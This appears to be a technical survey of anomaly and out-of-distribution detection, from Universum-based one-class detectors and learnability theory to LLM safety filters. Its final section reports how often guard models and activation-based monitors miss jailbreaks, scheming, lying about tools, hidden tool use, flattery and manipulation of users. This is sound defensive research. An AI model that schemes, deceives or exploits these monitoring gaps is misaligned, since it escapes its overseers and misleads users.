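### Which samples help

For DOC3, objects and noise were useful Universum samples on most textures, and other textures added little. Objects were much better than noise for tile, noise was much better for wood, and the two were equally good for leather. For carpet, objects helped and noise slightly lowered the average.

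Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres suggest that other textures fail because they are too similar to the training data. They point to the squared-cosine correlation from Theorem 2, which for raw pixels is 90% to 94% with other textures and 70% to 74% with objects and noise.

On raw pixels, however, this measure mostly reflects brightness and contrast. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so all images point in broadly the same direction. A uniform grey image has a correlation of 75% with the random noise, because the average noise value is 1/2, the average squared value is 1/3, and (1/2)²/(1/3) = 0.75. Two unrelated images with an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12 have a correlation of about 89%, so a plant could not use this measure to judge whether two products look alike.

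Another possible reason textures did badly is that DOC3 encourages the detector to ignore the ways in which Universum samples differ from each other. Carpet, tile and wood differ in their surface patterns, but a detector for leather has to notice small changes in the surface. Objects also differ in shape and position, which matter less for finding a cut in leather. The experiments do not test this explanation.

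Both sets of real images include damaged items as well as good ones, which could be a mistake. If a good bottle and a chipped bottle both have to score exactly 1, the detector learns to ignore the chip. That is harmless if chips look nothing like the defects it needs to find, but scratches on a metal nut may resemble scratches on a screw. Training once with only good objects and once with both kinds would show whether the damaged ones hurt detection.

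Another way to get Universum samples is to make them from the training data. *Universum-inspired Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Han, Geng and Chen, 2022) blends two images from different classes, such as a dog and a cat, and treats the result as belonging to neither. It uses these blends in contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for images of the same class and different features for images of different classes. With a ResNet-50 network, the classifier reached 81.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 5.2 percentage points more than the previous best method in the paper's comparison.

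Adding the blends only as extra negatives did not work very well. Also using them to calculate a centre for each class worked better. Han and colleagues warn that a blend can accidentally resemble a real class, as when a 1 blended with a 4 still looks like a 4. Their method pushes Universum samples away from the known classes, so its success does not support placing them on a one-class boundary. A one-class detector also has no second class to blend, though a factory could try blending images of good screws with images of bottles.

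### Feature correlation and detection

Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres also measured this correlation for the learned features, and they attribute DOC3's improvement to the drop in correlation. The table gives their measurements in percent. The last column shows the change in average AUC from the plain hinge to DOC3, in percentage points.

| Texture | Universum | Raw pixels | Plain hinge | DOC3 | Change in AUC |
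|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | noise | 73.8 | 99.9 | 17.5 | −0.7 |
| Carpet | objects | 73.8 | 97.1 | 28.8 | +6.4 |
| Carpet | textures | 92.4 | 99.9 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| Leather | noise | 70.1 | 99.3 | 42.1 | +20.2 |
| Leather | objects | 70.7 | 91.9 | 23.5 | +20.4 |
| Leather | textures | 93.6 | 99.3 | 97.0 | −0.3 |
| Tile | noise | 71.2 | 99.8 | 54.2 | +2.4 |
| Tile | objects | 71.5 | 92.8 | 31.3 | +14.2 |
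| Tile | textures | 89.9 | 99.6 | 89.3 | +2.1 |
| Wood | noise | 69.5 | 99.8 | 39.8 | +42.8 |
| Wood | objects | 69.8 | 93.5 | 41.9 | +28.4 |
| Wood | textures | 91.7 | 99.7 | 64.4 | +8.4 |

The correlation is lower after DOC3 training in every row. This is good evidence that DOC3 changes the features and that its networks are further from collapse than the plain ones. The plain hinge detector for carpet had the same AUC, to one decimal place, in all ten runs. If all the feature vectors lie almost on one line, the score depends mainly on their length, and the networks may all have learned the same simple property, such as brightness.

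The table gives less support to the idea that lower correlation leads to better detection. Carpet with noise had the largest drop in correlation, from 99.9% to 17.5%, yet its AUC went down slightly. Wood with noise had a smaller drop and the largest improvement in AUC. Across the twelve rows, the correlation coefficient between the size of the drop and the change in AUC is only about 0.4, and the rows are not independent because each texture appears three times.

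A network can separate carpet from noise using features that have nothing to do with damaged carpet, so low correlation with Universum samples does not guarantee that it has learned anything useful about defects. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres do not report this correlation for the networks trained with negatives. Without that comparison, the lower correlation can't explain why DOC3 would be better than outlier exposure.

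### Settings chosen with the test anomalies

For each normal class, Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres chose the settings that gave the best AUC on the test set, which a factory without examples of defects could not do. They concede that this is impractical but call it the current norm.

The size of the resulting advantage is hard to estimate, but PLAD offers an example. Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres found that PLAD's published Fashion-MNIST results used the best AUC reached at any time during training. In their re-run, the average AUC was 92.2% when measured this way and 89.6% at the end of training. They rightly object that test results cannot be used to choose when to stop training a one-class detector, but using them to choose λ, the learning rate or C_U/C has the same problem.

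DOC3 may benefit more than the plain hinge because it has an extra setting to tune. On CIFAR-10, the search also seems to have been larger than the paper describes. The text gives 0.5 and 1 as the candidate values of C_U/C, but the selected values for cars, ships and trucks are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05.

Δ hardly affects the results, so the difficult choice is C_U/C. For the same kind of noise, the selected ratio was 0.01 for carpet and leather, 0.1 for tile and 1 for wood. A plant that tuned its detector on leather with known defects therefore could not assume that the same ratio would suit wood. An experiment would better show how DOC3 performs on a new production line if it chose the settings using only normal samples, perhaps by Dhar and Cherkassky's rule about false alarms, or fixed one setting for all products in advance.

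All these DOC3 results come from the method's developers, Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres. They have published their code, so other researchers can check the results. A brief search found no independent replication and no newer deep Universum method for anomaly detection published since 2024, but it was too narrow to rule out either. The experiments used small networks, so it is also unclear whether the gains would hold in a detector with strong pretrained features.

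## Detecting anomalies unlike any seen before

All the tests described so far used anomalies that someone had already collected. A factory also needs to catch defects that nobody has photographed, such as the mark a tool would leave if it broke. DOC3's bound limits only false alarms, so it gives no assurance that such defects will be caught. Any assurance about missed anomalies requires assumptions about where new anomalies can lie.

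### Why no detector works for every anomaly

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied a learner trained only on normal samples and tested on a mixture in which a share α of inputs comes from an unknown distribution of anomalies. Its overall error is again the false alarm rate weighted by the share of normal inputs, 1 − α, plus the miss rate weighted by α.

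A "case" here is one normal distribution paired with one anomaly distribution. Detection is learnable for a collection of cases if, as the number of training samples grows, a single learner gets close to the lowest error its type of model can reach in each case.

No detector can accept every good sample and reject every anomaly if the two distributions overlap. Suppose a plant measures only the length of its screws. Good screws are equally likely to have any length from 30 to 32 mm, and anomalies any length from 31 to 33 mm. A sensible detector accepts everything from 30 to 31 mm and rejects everything above 32 mm. Screws between 31 and 32 mm could be either good or anomalous, so accepting them lets some anomalies through and rejecting them discards some good screws.

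| Share of anomalies α | Error if it accepts 31–32 mm | Error if it rejects 31–32 mm | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% | 5% |

For any fixed rule, the error changes linearly with α. The lowest possible error rises to 25% and then falls, so no single rule can match it for every α. The learner also cannot tell from good screws alone which α it will face. Fang and colleagues prove that one-class detectors built from standard neural networks fail in this sense whenever the collection includes a case with overlap and α can take any value.

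The result depends on comparing the learner with a rule that is given α. Plant operators who know defects are rare could accept the overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, treat α as known, and under their definition some cases with overlap become learnable. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, fit the theory to the usual evaluation metrics and again prove several impossibility theorems, so changing the performance measure does not remove the difficulty altogether.

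Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Suppose 1,000 good screws have 1,000 different lengths between 30 and 32 mm. Perhaps good screws can have any length in this range and all anomalies are longer, or perhaps good screws come in only a billion exact lengths and every anomaly has one other exact length within the same range. The training set would look the same in both cases. A detector that fills in the gaps between its samples is right in the first case but misses every anomaly in the second. A detector that leaves the gaps open flags almost every new good screw in both. Collecting more screws does not solve the problem, because the number of exact lengths could be larger still.

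No real plant makes screws like this, but a learner that has to succeed in every case must handle them. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) across all cases without overlap, where α is the fraction of anomalies. With 5% anomalies, that limit is 4.75%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 5%.

Garov and Chaudhuri's proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection becomes learnable if a model class with a finite VC dimension always contains a model that makes no errors. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the models in a class can sort into two groups in every possible way. Fang and colleagues had shown the impossibility only for classes where this number is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample has a VC dimension of 1.

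### The hinge detector has to guess a direction

The one-class hinge detector has a similar problem even without strange distributions. Suppose all good screws have the features (1, 1). If anomalies have the features (3, −1), the weights w = (0, 1) detect them, because anomalies score −1 and good screws score 1. If anomalies have the features (−1, 3) instead, w = (1, 0) detects them.

No single w catches both kinds of anomaly and still accepts good screws. The point (1, 1) lies halfway between the two anomalies, so its score is the average of theirs. If both anomalies score below 1, good screws do too. The training data contain only (1, 1), so they can't show which direction matters. A ball of radius 1 around (1, 1) rejects both anomalies without requiring a choice of direction.

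Fang and colleagues call the missing property "compatibility". For each normal distribution, the model class must contain a single detector that comes close to both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate for every permitted anomaly distribution. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when inputs are bounded and the number of possible normal distributions is finite. In the example, half-spaces fail the condition, while balls satisfy it as long as no anomaly lies inside the ball.

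### Assumptions that make learning possible

Garov and Chaudhuri work out what kind of learning different assumptions allow. In their strictest sense of learning, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is known in advance. In a looser sense, the learner keeps collecting samples until it has enough, with no limit known beforehand.

| Assumption | Learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
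|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | yes | if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of either group changes gradually, at a known rate | yes | if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | not in two or more dimensions | no |
| As above, and normal data have a probability density | yes | no |

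With a known gap, the learner draws a ball of radius τ around each training sample and accepts whatever falls inside a ball. It never accepts an anomaly, and it raises fewer false alarms as the balls cover more of the normal region. If τ is 0.5 mm and three good screws measure 30.2, 31.1 and 31.9 mm, the balls cover every length from 30 to 32 mm.

The number of balls needed grows rapidly with the number of features. Covering a square with sides of 2 takes at least six balls of radius 0.5, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with the same side length takes more than 400,000. The plant also has to know τ, which it cannot determine from good screws. The image of a screw with a hairline scratch may be very close to that of a good screw.

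A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the learner can accept everything between its samples. Garov and Chaudhuri show why this can fail when almost all the normal data lies on the edge of a circle. Any finite set of samples on the edge forms a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the learner rejects nearly all new normal samples.

Fang and colleagues give another condition, under which large enough fully connected networks can handle all cases without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs of a given size is finite, but for CIFAR-sized images it has about 7,400 digits, so the theorem is of little practical use with a real training set.

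Despite these results, detectors can work in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri find it plausible that they do because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties such as a gap. Users therefore need a reason to expect that new anomalies will have these properties too.

### How known anomalies can make others harder to find

A detector can learn which directions matter by training on some anomalies. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested how this affects detection of other anomalies. They used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, satellite data, and measurements of misuse of mobile-phone radio frequencies. In each test, one class was normal and a second supplied labelled anomalies for training. With the threshold set to give a fixed false alarm rate, they measured recall, the share of anomalies caught, separately for each remaining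 class.

Ye and colleagues compared six detectors. They trained Deep SVDD and an autoencoder on normal data alone, and trained Deep SAD, the hypersphere classifier and two modified autoencoders on the labelled anomalies as well. They report similar trends for all six, which they illustrate with Deep SVDD and Deep SAD.

When tops were the normal class and the labelled anomalies were shirts, which look similar, recall rose strongly for shirts and pullovers. For classes unlike shirts, such as boots, recall stayed about the same or fell significantly. The contrast was starker in the radio data, where training on one type of misuse raised recall on that type and a closely related one from almost zero to more than 93%, but recall on two other types dropped by more than 50%.

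Labelled anomalies that looked very different from normal data did much less harm. With sneakers as the labelled anomalies, recall rose to at least 80% for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags and was fairly stable for everything else. Using both shirts and sneakers helped with most classes, but recall for trousers, which are relatively unlike both, fell in all three mixtures that Ye and colleagues tried.

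Ye and colleagues suggest that labelled anomalies close to the normal data probably change the scoring function more, and unevenly. Deep SAD's loss fits this explanation, because its penalty is largest for anomalies near the centre of the normal features.

A calculation with two features shows how large the effect can be. In normal samples, the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The labelled anomalies differ only in the mean of the first feature, which is 1.5. One detector uses the distance from the centre. The other is the best detector for telling the labelled anomalies from normal samples, so it uses only the first feature. Both have a false alarm rate of 5%.

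| Anomalies | Recall, distance from centre | Recall, first feature only |
|---|---|---|
| First feature shifted by 1.5 (labelled) | 25% | 44% |
| Second feature shifted by 3 (not in training) | 77% | 5% |

Training with labelled anomalies makes the detector better at finding anomalies of the same kind, but leaves it no better than chance at finding the other kind, which was much easier to detect without them. Averaging the results for both kinds would hide this difference.

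*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) examined a similar bias with coloured digits. The only anomalies used to train one classifier were blue. A generator then altered anomalous images so that the classifier would label them normal. This worked roughly as expected for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight, apparently because the classifier had learned to detect blue.

The large auxiliary sets used in outlier exposure are more varied, which reduces this risk. A plant with photographs of only one common defect is in the situation Ye and colleagues studied, and should check whether training on those photographs makes the detector worse at finding other defects.

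### Near and distant anomalies

Benchmarks usually separate near anomalies, which resemble the normal data, from far ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, image benchmarks such as those in OpenOOD v1.5 typically use CIFAR-100 images as near anomalies and photos of house numbers as far ones. Near anomalies are often harder to detect, but not always. In Wan and colleagues' tests without auxiliary images, a CIFAR-10 classifier missed more near anomalies than far ones, but a CIFAR-100 classifier missed slightly more far ones.

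In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) made the comparison on a much larger collection of 158 datasets of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeat recordings. The datasets came from the UCR archive, whose series have one channel, and the UEA archive, whose series have several. Each dataset served as normal in turn, and the others supplied the anomalies. Anomalies counted as near if they came from a dataset of the same type as the normal one, such as another set of heartbeat recordings, and as far if they came from a dataset of a different type.

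Lunardi and colleagues also prevent a form of leakage by training with far auxiliary outliers when the test anomalies are near, and vice versa. If auxiliary and test outliers came from the same datasets, a detector could learn to recognise those datasets, and its score would then overstate how well it detects new kinds of anomaly.

The table gives the percentage of anomalies missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal series. HyperTF, the paper's method, combines features from the signal and its frequency spectrum and rescales them to length 1. KNN+ and SSD+ are older methods that also train the features to group samples of the same class. MixOE uses blending to make the auxiliary data more varied.

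| Method | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN+ | 14.45 | 5.71 | 12.31 | 8.97 |
| SSD+ | 12.93 | 4.30 | 10.03 | 6.66 |
| HyperTF | 12.91 | 2.12 | 6.05 | 3.30 |
| HyperTF with auxiliary outliers | 12.56 | 1.90 | 4.94 | 4.21 |
| HyperTF with auxiliary outliers and MixOE | 12.54 | 1.92 | 4.88 | 3.03 |

Without auxiliary data, HyperTF missed near anomalies about six times as often as far ones on UCR and nearly twice as often on UEA. Auxiliary outliers that differed from the test anomalies brought only small gains, and on UEA's far anomalies they raised the miss rate from 3.30% to 4.21%.

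That increase was confined to the less common types of far anomalies, which are pooled into one group. The miss rate for this group rose from 1.32% to 5.55%, while the rate fell slightly in each of the five largest groups, including audio and heartbeat recordings. This resembles the uneven effect that Ye and colleagues found, though the cause could differ.

With classifier confidence as the score, ordinary outlier exposure missed between 69% and 76% of anomalies in each of the four tests. It missed more near anomalies than a classifier trained without auxiliary data that used the same kind of score (73% versus 67% on UCR, and 76% versus 63% on UEA).

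Some of the near errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. The UCR list includes FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain. Both have 2,850 test series of the same length in two classes, and their names suggest that they differ only in the size of the training set. If so, a detector trained to treat one as normal has no basis for flagging the other as anomalous. Similar pairs appear elsewhere in the list, so the gap between near and far on UCR could be partly artificial.

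### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

Human judgement of what is "near" can also mislead. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained classifiers on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, divided into four disease classes and one healthy class. The test anomalies were cars, textures and flowers. Shah expected flowers to be the hardest to detect because they look most like leaves.

Several methods also used 1,600 auxiliary images from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The table gives AUC in percent.

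| Method | Auxiliary images | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | no | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | no | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| WOODS | yes, mixed with leaves and unlabelled | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Extra "none of these" class | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

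Energy fine-tuning computes E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) from the class outputs and adds two squared hinge losses. One penalises leaf images whose energy is above a chosen limit, and the other penalises auxiliary images whose energy is below a second limit. Unlike softmax confidence, the energy changes when the same amount is added to every output, so it can distinguish the outputs 8, 2 and 1 from −2, −8 and −9.

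Cars were about as hard to detect as flowers for most methods, and both were harder than textures. With softmax confidence, the AUC for cars and flowers was below chance. After energy fine-tuning, flowers were slightly easier to detect than cars.

Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound rather than a fair competitor, because it needs labelled outliers from the start. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning use the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers. The extra-class network differs from them in starting from the pretrained ImageNet weights instead of the finished leaf classifier, and in having separate yes-or-no outputs. Its near-perfect results deserve a closer look, since adding a class is also the simplest way to use the auxiliary images.

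These high results may not show how well the network would detect new diseases. All the anomalies come from other image collections, so a network could score highly by recognising photographs from the apple-leaf dataset. A harder test would leave one disease out of training and treat it as the anomaly. Its photographs would come from the same orchards and cameras as the rest and show the same kind of leaves.

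The study is also limited to one dataset and one small pretrained network, with only a small search for settings. Shah gives two different AUCs for softmax confidence on flowers, both poor: 41.5% (below chance) in the main results and 58% (above chance) in a later analysis.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

In a later analysis, Shah also scored images by the distance from their features in the original leaf classifier to those of the five nearest training images. This gave an AUC of 81% on flowers, far better than either figure for confidence. The features already contained information about unfamiliarity that the class probabilities did not show.

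In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most OOD detectors have this kind of mismatch built in. Confidence measures whether the model is unsure which known class an input belongs to, and feature distance measures whether the network represents the input unusually. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution.

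A classifier's confidence can be low for a common kind of input and high for a kind it has never seen. A picture of a good screw half hidden by a washer may get low confidence because it fits two classes, although such pictures are common on the line. A bottle may get high confidence because it has the features that separate screws from nuts.

Feature distance fails when the network never learned the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to tell cats from dogs during training, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from each class average relative to the spread of the features, had an AUC of 53.7%.

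Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. For each set of anomalies, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and anomalies, which a real detector could not do. Even this "oracle" made errors on the harder sets. They call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the features. This claim is too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot.

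Their other feature experiment is more convincing. They used the test anomalies to select the most useful directions in feature space and measured Mahalanobis distance only along those, which improved the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the 32 directions chosen for one set of anomalies made detection worse on photographs of textures and of wild plants and animals. The useful directions therefore depend on the anomalies, as they did for the hinge detector with anomalies at (3, −1) and (−1, 3).

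Much of this applies to one-class detectors too. They have no class probabilities to misread, but their score still depends entirely on the features. If the network gives a scratched screw the same features as a good one, no weight vector or threshold can separate them.

Li and colleagues go further and call the use of supervised models for OOD detection fundamentally flawed, with no easy fix. They extend the criticism to outlier exposure and larger models, and argue that generative models have fundamental limits of their own. If this means that supervised methods fail in practice, it is hard to reconcile with HyperTF, a supervised method that missed only about 6% of near anomalies on UEA without auxiliary data. Garov and Chaudhuri's theory also shows that distance is a sound test if the features keep a known gap between normal inputs and anomalies, because any input close enough to a training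 sample is then normal. The experiment with dogs shows that a network may not preserve such a gap, so the user has to test for it.

A factory inspecting screws needs to detect damage and still accept a good screw under a new lamp, so checking whether an input comes from the training distribution doesn't quite fit the task. When two distributions overlap, a single input may not even reveal which one it came from. A test of novelty detection should directly measure how well the detector finds damage.

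### What a fair test must hold out

To test whether the detector can find a type of defect it has never seen, the plant has to hold out every example of that type, such as all the scratches. Holding out only some photographs of scratches tests whether the detector finds more scratches. The held-out type must be absent from the labelled anomalies and auxiliary images, and ideally from any labelled data used to pretrain the network.

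It must also play no part in choosing settings, unlike the test anomalies in the DOC3 experiments. The plant could use some defect types to tune the detector and others for the final test:

| Purpose | Normal images | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | good screws | bottles and dents |
| Choosing settings | other good screws | cracks |
| Setting the threshold | a fresh batch of good screws | none |
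| Final test | a later batch, including some under a new lamp | scratches and rust |

The plant should then hold out each defect type in turn, training a detector without it and including it in the final test. Each time, it should also train a second detector without dents or bottles. Comparing the two detectors shows which defects the extra samples make easier or harder to find.

The pictures of defects and bottles should come from the same camera and belt as those of the good screws. Objects very unlike screws, such as bottles and cars, can form a separate test, but results on them should not count toward the score for scratches. The later batch of good screws tests whether the detector mistakes harmless changes for damage.

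Results should include the false alarm rate and the miss rate for each defect type at the threshold chosen beforehand, because an average can hide one type that the detector almost always misses. Small samples also leave the miss rate uncertain. If the detector catches all 30 examples of a held-out defect, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

Even a careful test of this kind predicts performance on future defects only if they are about as hard to detect as the held-out types. That assumption is reasonable when worn tools and faulty material cause the defects, but it fails if someone searches for inputs that the detector will accept.

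## Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe inputs

On a production line for screws, unfamiliar items are usually also unwanted, so a detector of unfamiliar images roughly meets the plant's needs. A chatbot's safety filter has to test separately for inputs that are unlike the training data and inputs that are dangerous, because an input can be either one alone, both, or neither.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
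| Like the training data | A request in English for a bread recipe | A request in plain English for a letter threatening a neighbour |
| Unlike the training data | The recipe request in Swahili | The request for a threatening letter in Swahili |

A detector trained on harmless English conversations will tend to accept both requests in the first row and flag both in the second. It then misses the harmful plain English request for a threatening letter and wrongly flags a request for a recipe. A more accurate boundary might not help, because the request for the letter may lie inside the true normal region.

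The usual alternative is a guard model, a classifier trained on text labelled safe or unsafe. It directly predicts whether an input is unsafe but can go wrong on inputs unlike its training data, so some filters combine it with anomaly detection. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures how far a prompt's features lie from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data, and treats the prompt as unfamiliar only if it is far from both. A common kind of harmful request therefore counts as familiar, and the classifier has to identify it as unsafe.

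### Adding a novelty detector to a guard model

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much a novelty detector adds. They trained guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure, and then tested the models on those seven.

Feng and colleagues' best single novelty detector fits a normal distribution to the guard model's activations (the numbers inside the network) on safe training conversations, then computes each new conversation's Mahalanobis distance from that distribution. The final score is the guard model's score plus λ times this distance. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of the known kind of unsafe conversation, much as Dhar and Cherkassky chose the weight of their Universum samples.

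The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations caught when the threshold flags 1% of familiar safe ones. The guard model is built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | Guard model and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Known from training | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety training) | 46.3 | 64.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 |
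| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rises from 38.8% to 44.8%, but this average includes the known kind. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, it rises from 31.3% to 38.1%. The gain is useful, but the combined filter still misses most of the failures it was meant to catch.

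Training on more kinds of harmful data did not reliably close the gap either. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the remaining one. The added variety clearly helped when the remaining kind was hidden tool use or scheming, but it made little difference for most of the others.

They also tested 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none, and the combined filter flagged 98.4%. The guard model's result does not show that it works in Swahili, since it flagged none of the insecure code either. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the distance measure reduced the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average detection. None of the tests focused on harmful conversations in Swahili. These may now look familiar too, in which case only the guard model would be left to catch them.

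### Training on safe text alone

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, dispense with harmful examples. They argue that adversarial prompts have to deviate from typical language, so a filter only needs to learn what safe prompts look like. Their method, T3, works in three steps:

1. Three existing embedding models each turn a prompt into a vector of length 1.
2. For each model, T3 computes four numbers from the prompt's nearest neighbours. One records whether the prompt lies close enough to any safe reference prompt.
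3. A one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel learns the region that these twelve numbers occupy for safe prompts. Another version uses a mixture of normal distributions instead.

The training data were about 40,000 supposedly safe prompts. According to the paper's appendix, they include text from hh-rlhf, whose "safe" examples contain a lot of toxic language, as Ganguly and colleagues themselves point out.

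They describe their main error figure as the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones, but it is most likely the share of harmful prompts missed when the filter accepts 95% of safe ones. One test, OR-Bench, has 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, and the mixture version's error on it is 22.17%. That is 133 out of 600, but it does not correspond to any whole number out of 1,500. Almost all the other results on this test follow the same pattern.

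The next table gives this error, in percent, for the support vector version and for the best competing system on each test. The competitors are all guard models or commercial moderation services.

| Harmful test data | T3 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0 | 51.7 |
| Davidson | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| Civil Comments | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| AdvBench | 17.3 | 66.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4 | 66.9 |
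| HarmBench | 58.5 | 36.0 |
| BeaverTails | 87.6 | 72.7 |

T3 does extremely well on some tests and badly on others. Its AUC is only 60.8% on BeaverTails, which consists of requests for harmful content. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmful prompts must be atypical.

The best results could also be explained more simply by genre. The safe prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval and Davidson contain social media posts. A detector that separated the two by genre would flag a friendly post as readily as a hateful one. OR-Bench removes much of this difference, because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark and T3 trains on some of the safe ones. On OR-Bench, the support vector version has an AUC of 93.4%, almost the same as the 93.1% of DuoGuard, a guard model trained on harmful examples.

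Another concern is that two of the four neighbour measures compare a prompt with the other prompts in the test batch. If a batch contains many similar harmful prompts, they are each other's nearest neighbours, which makes them easy to distinguish from safe text. In real traffic, a lone harmful prompt would have mostly safe neighbours. Without these two measures, T3's error on four test sets was 21–35%, compared with at most 1.6% for the full method.

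### Looking inside the language model

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) applied one-class detection to language models' activations. They fitted the detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on hateful language, jailbreak attacks and requests for harmful content.

Their own methods first use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activations as thousands of features, with only about a hundred active at a time. The simpler method, FreqMask-KM, groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. It scores an input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. LearnedMask-LoRA learns which features to keep in each cluster and measures how badly those features reconstruct the activations.

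The table shows the percentage of unsafe examples caught at a false alarm rate of 5%. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on both safe and unsafe examples.

| Method | Ministral 8B | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| One-class support vector machine | 69.4 | 18.5 | 25.2 | 56.7 | 51.2 |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 66.4 | 38.1 | 63.9 | 72.5 | 62.4 |
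| FreqMask-KM | 67.5 | 45.7 | 42.9 | 53.5 | 26.4 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 68.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 | 64.2 |
| Linear probe | 96.4 | 90.5 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.2 |

Chen and colleagues report that training without unsafe examples lowers AUC by 4 to 8 points. The gap is much larger at a threshold that a filter might use. On LLaMA3, FreqMask-KM has an AUC of 93.7% and the probe 97.2%, but the probe catches twice as many unsafe examples at such a threshold. The comparison favours the probe, since nobody can train on attacks that do not exist yet, and Chen and colleagues treat the probe only as an upper bound. Other supervised results are similarly high. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports an AUC of 98.1% for a classifier trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, with training and test prompts from the same collection.

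Deep SVDD does worst on all five models, and its AUC is below 50% on three of them. The one-class support vector machine, which does not learn its own features, does much better. This fits the earlier evidence that one-class training can ruin features, though the results do not show whether the features collapsed.

None of these studies trains a deep network with the one-class hinge loss, and none uses Universum samples. The one-class support vector machines come closest, because their slack penalty is a hinge. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), which looks for unusual activations, likewise uses other scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance. A safety filter has no obvious Universum, because Dhar and Gonzalez-Torres require samples that are neither normal nor anomalous, and a filter has to treat every prompt as either safe or unsafe.

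### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is unsafe, and a filter catches 95% of unsafe inputs but also flags 5% of safe ones. In a million inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and flag 49,995 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged inputs, about 0.2%, would be unsafe.

In general, if a share π of inputs is unsafe, d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

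πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

| Unsafe inputs | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 5% | 0.19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 5% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 0.94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 5% | 16% |

Even if a detector catches every unsafe input, its false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of unsafe inputs for half its alarms to be real.

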